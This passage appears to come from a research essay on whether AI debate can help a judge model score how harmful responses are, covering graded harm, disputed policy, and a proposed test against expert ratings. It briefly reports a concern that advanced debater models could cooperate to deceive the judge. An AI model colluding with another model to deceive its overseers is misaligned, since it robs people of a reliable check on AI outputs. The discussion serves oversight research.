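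Most debate experiments also use questions with exactly one right answer, while harm is a matter of degree. Suppose a response gives half of a dangerous procedure, and that half is already in public textbooks. A critic can truthfully argue that the response helps an attacker, and a defender that it adds little. The judge still has to decide how harmful the response is, and hearing the strongest case for each extreme may not make that decision more accurate.

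Debate cannot settle a disputed policy question, such as whether a model should give regulated advice at all. Without an agreed definition of harm, the judge may side with the debater that argues more persuasively for its own definition. A rubric written beforehand would limit the debate to whether the response meets specific criteria.

In a debate about dangerous content, the critic may have to explain what a technical detail makes possible to convince the judge that it matters. That explanation could make the transcript more dangerous than the original response, and models with safety training may refuse to write it. Engels and colleagues also raise the possibility that advanced debaters could cooperate to deceive the judge instead of exposing each other's errors.

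Debate would still require expert labels. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking whether the critic is better than the judge on the kind of output to be scored. For chemistry or biology, only specialists' scores can show that. A first test could reuse the experts' ratings from the FUSE study, whose judge, GPT-4o-mini, overrated the danger of chemistry and biology answers. Researchers could give GPT-4o-mini a much stronger model's critique and defence of each answer, and measure whether its scores move closer to the experts'.
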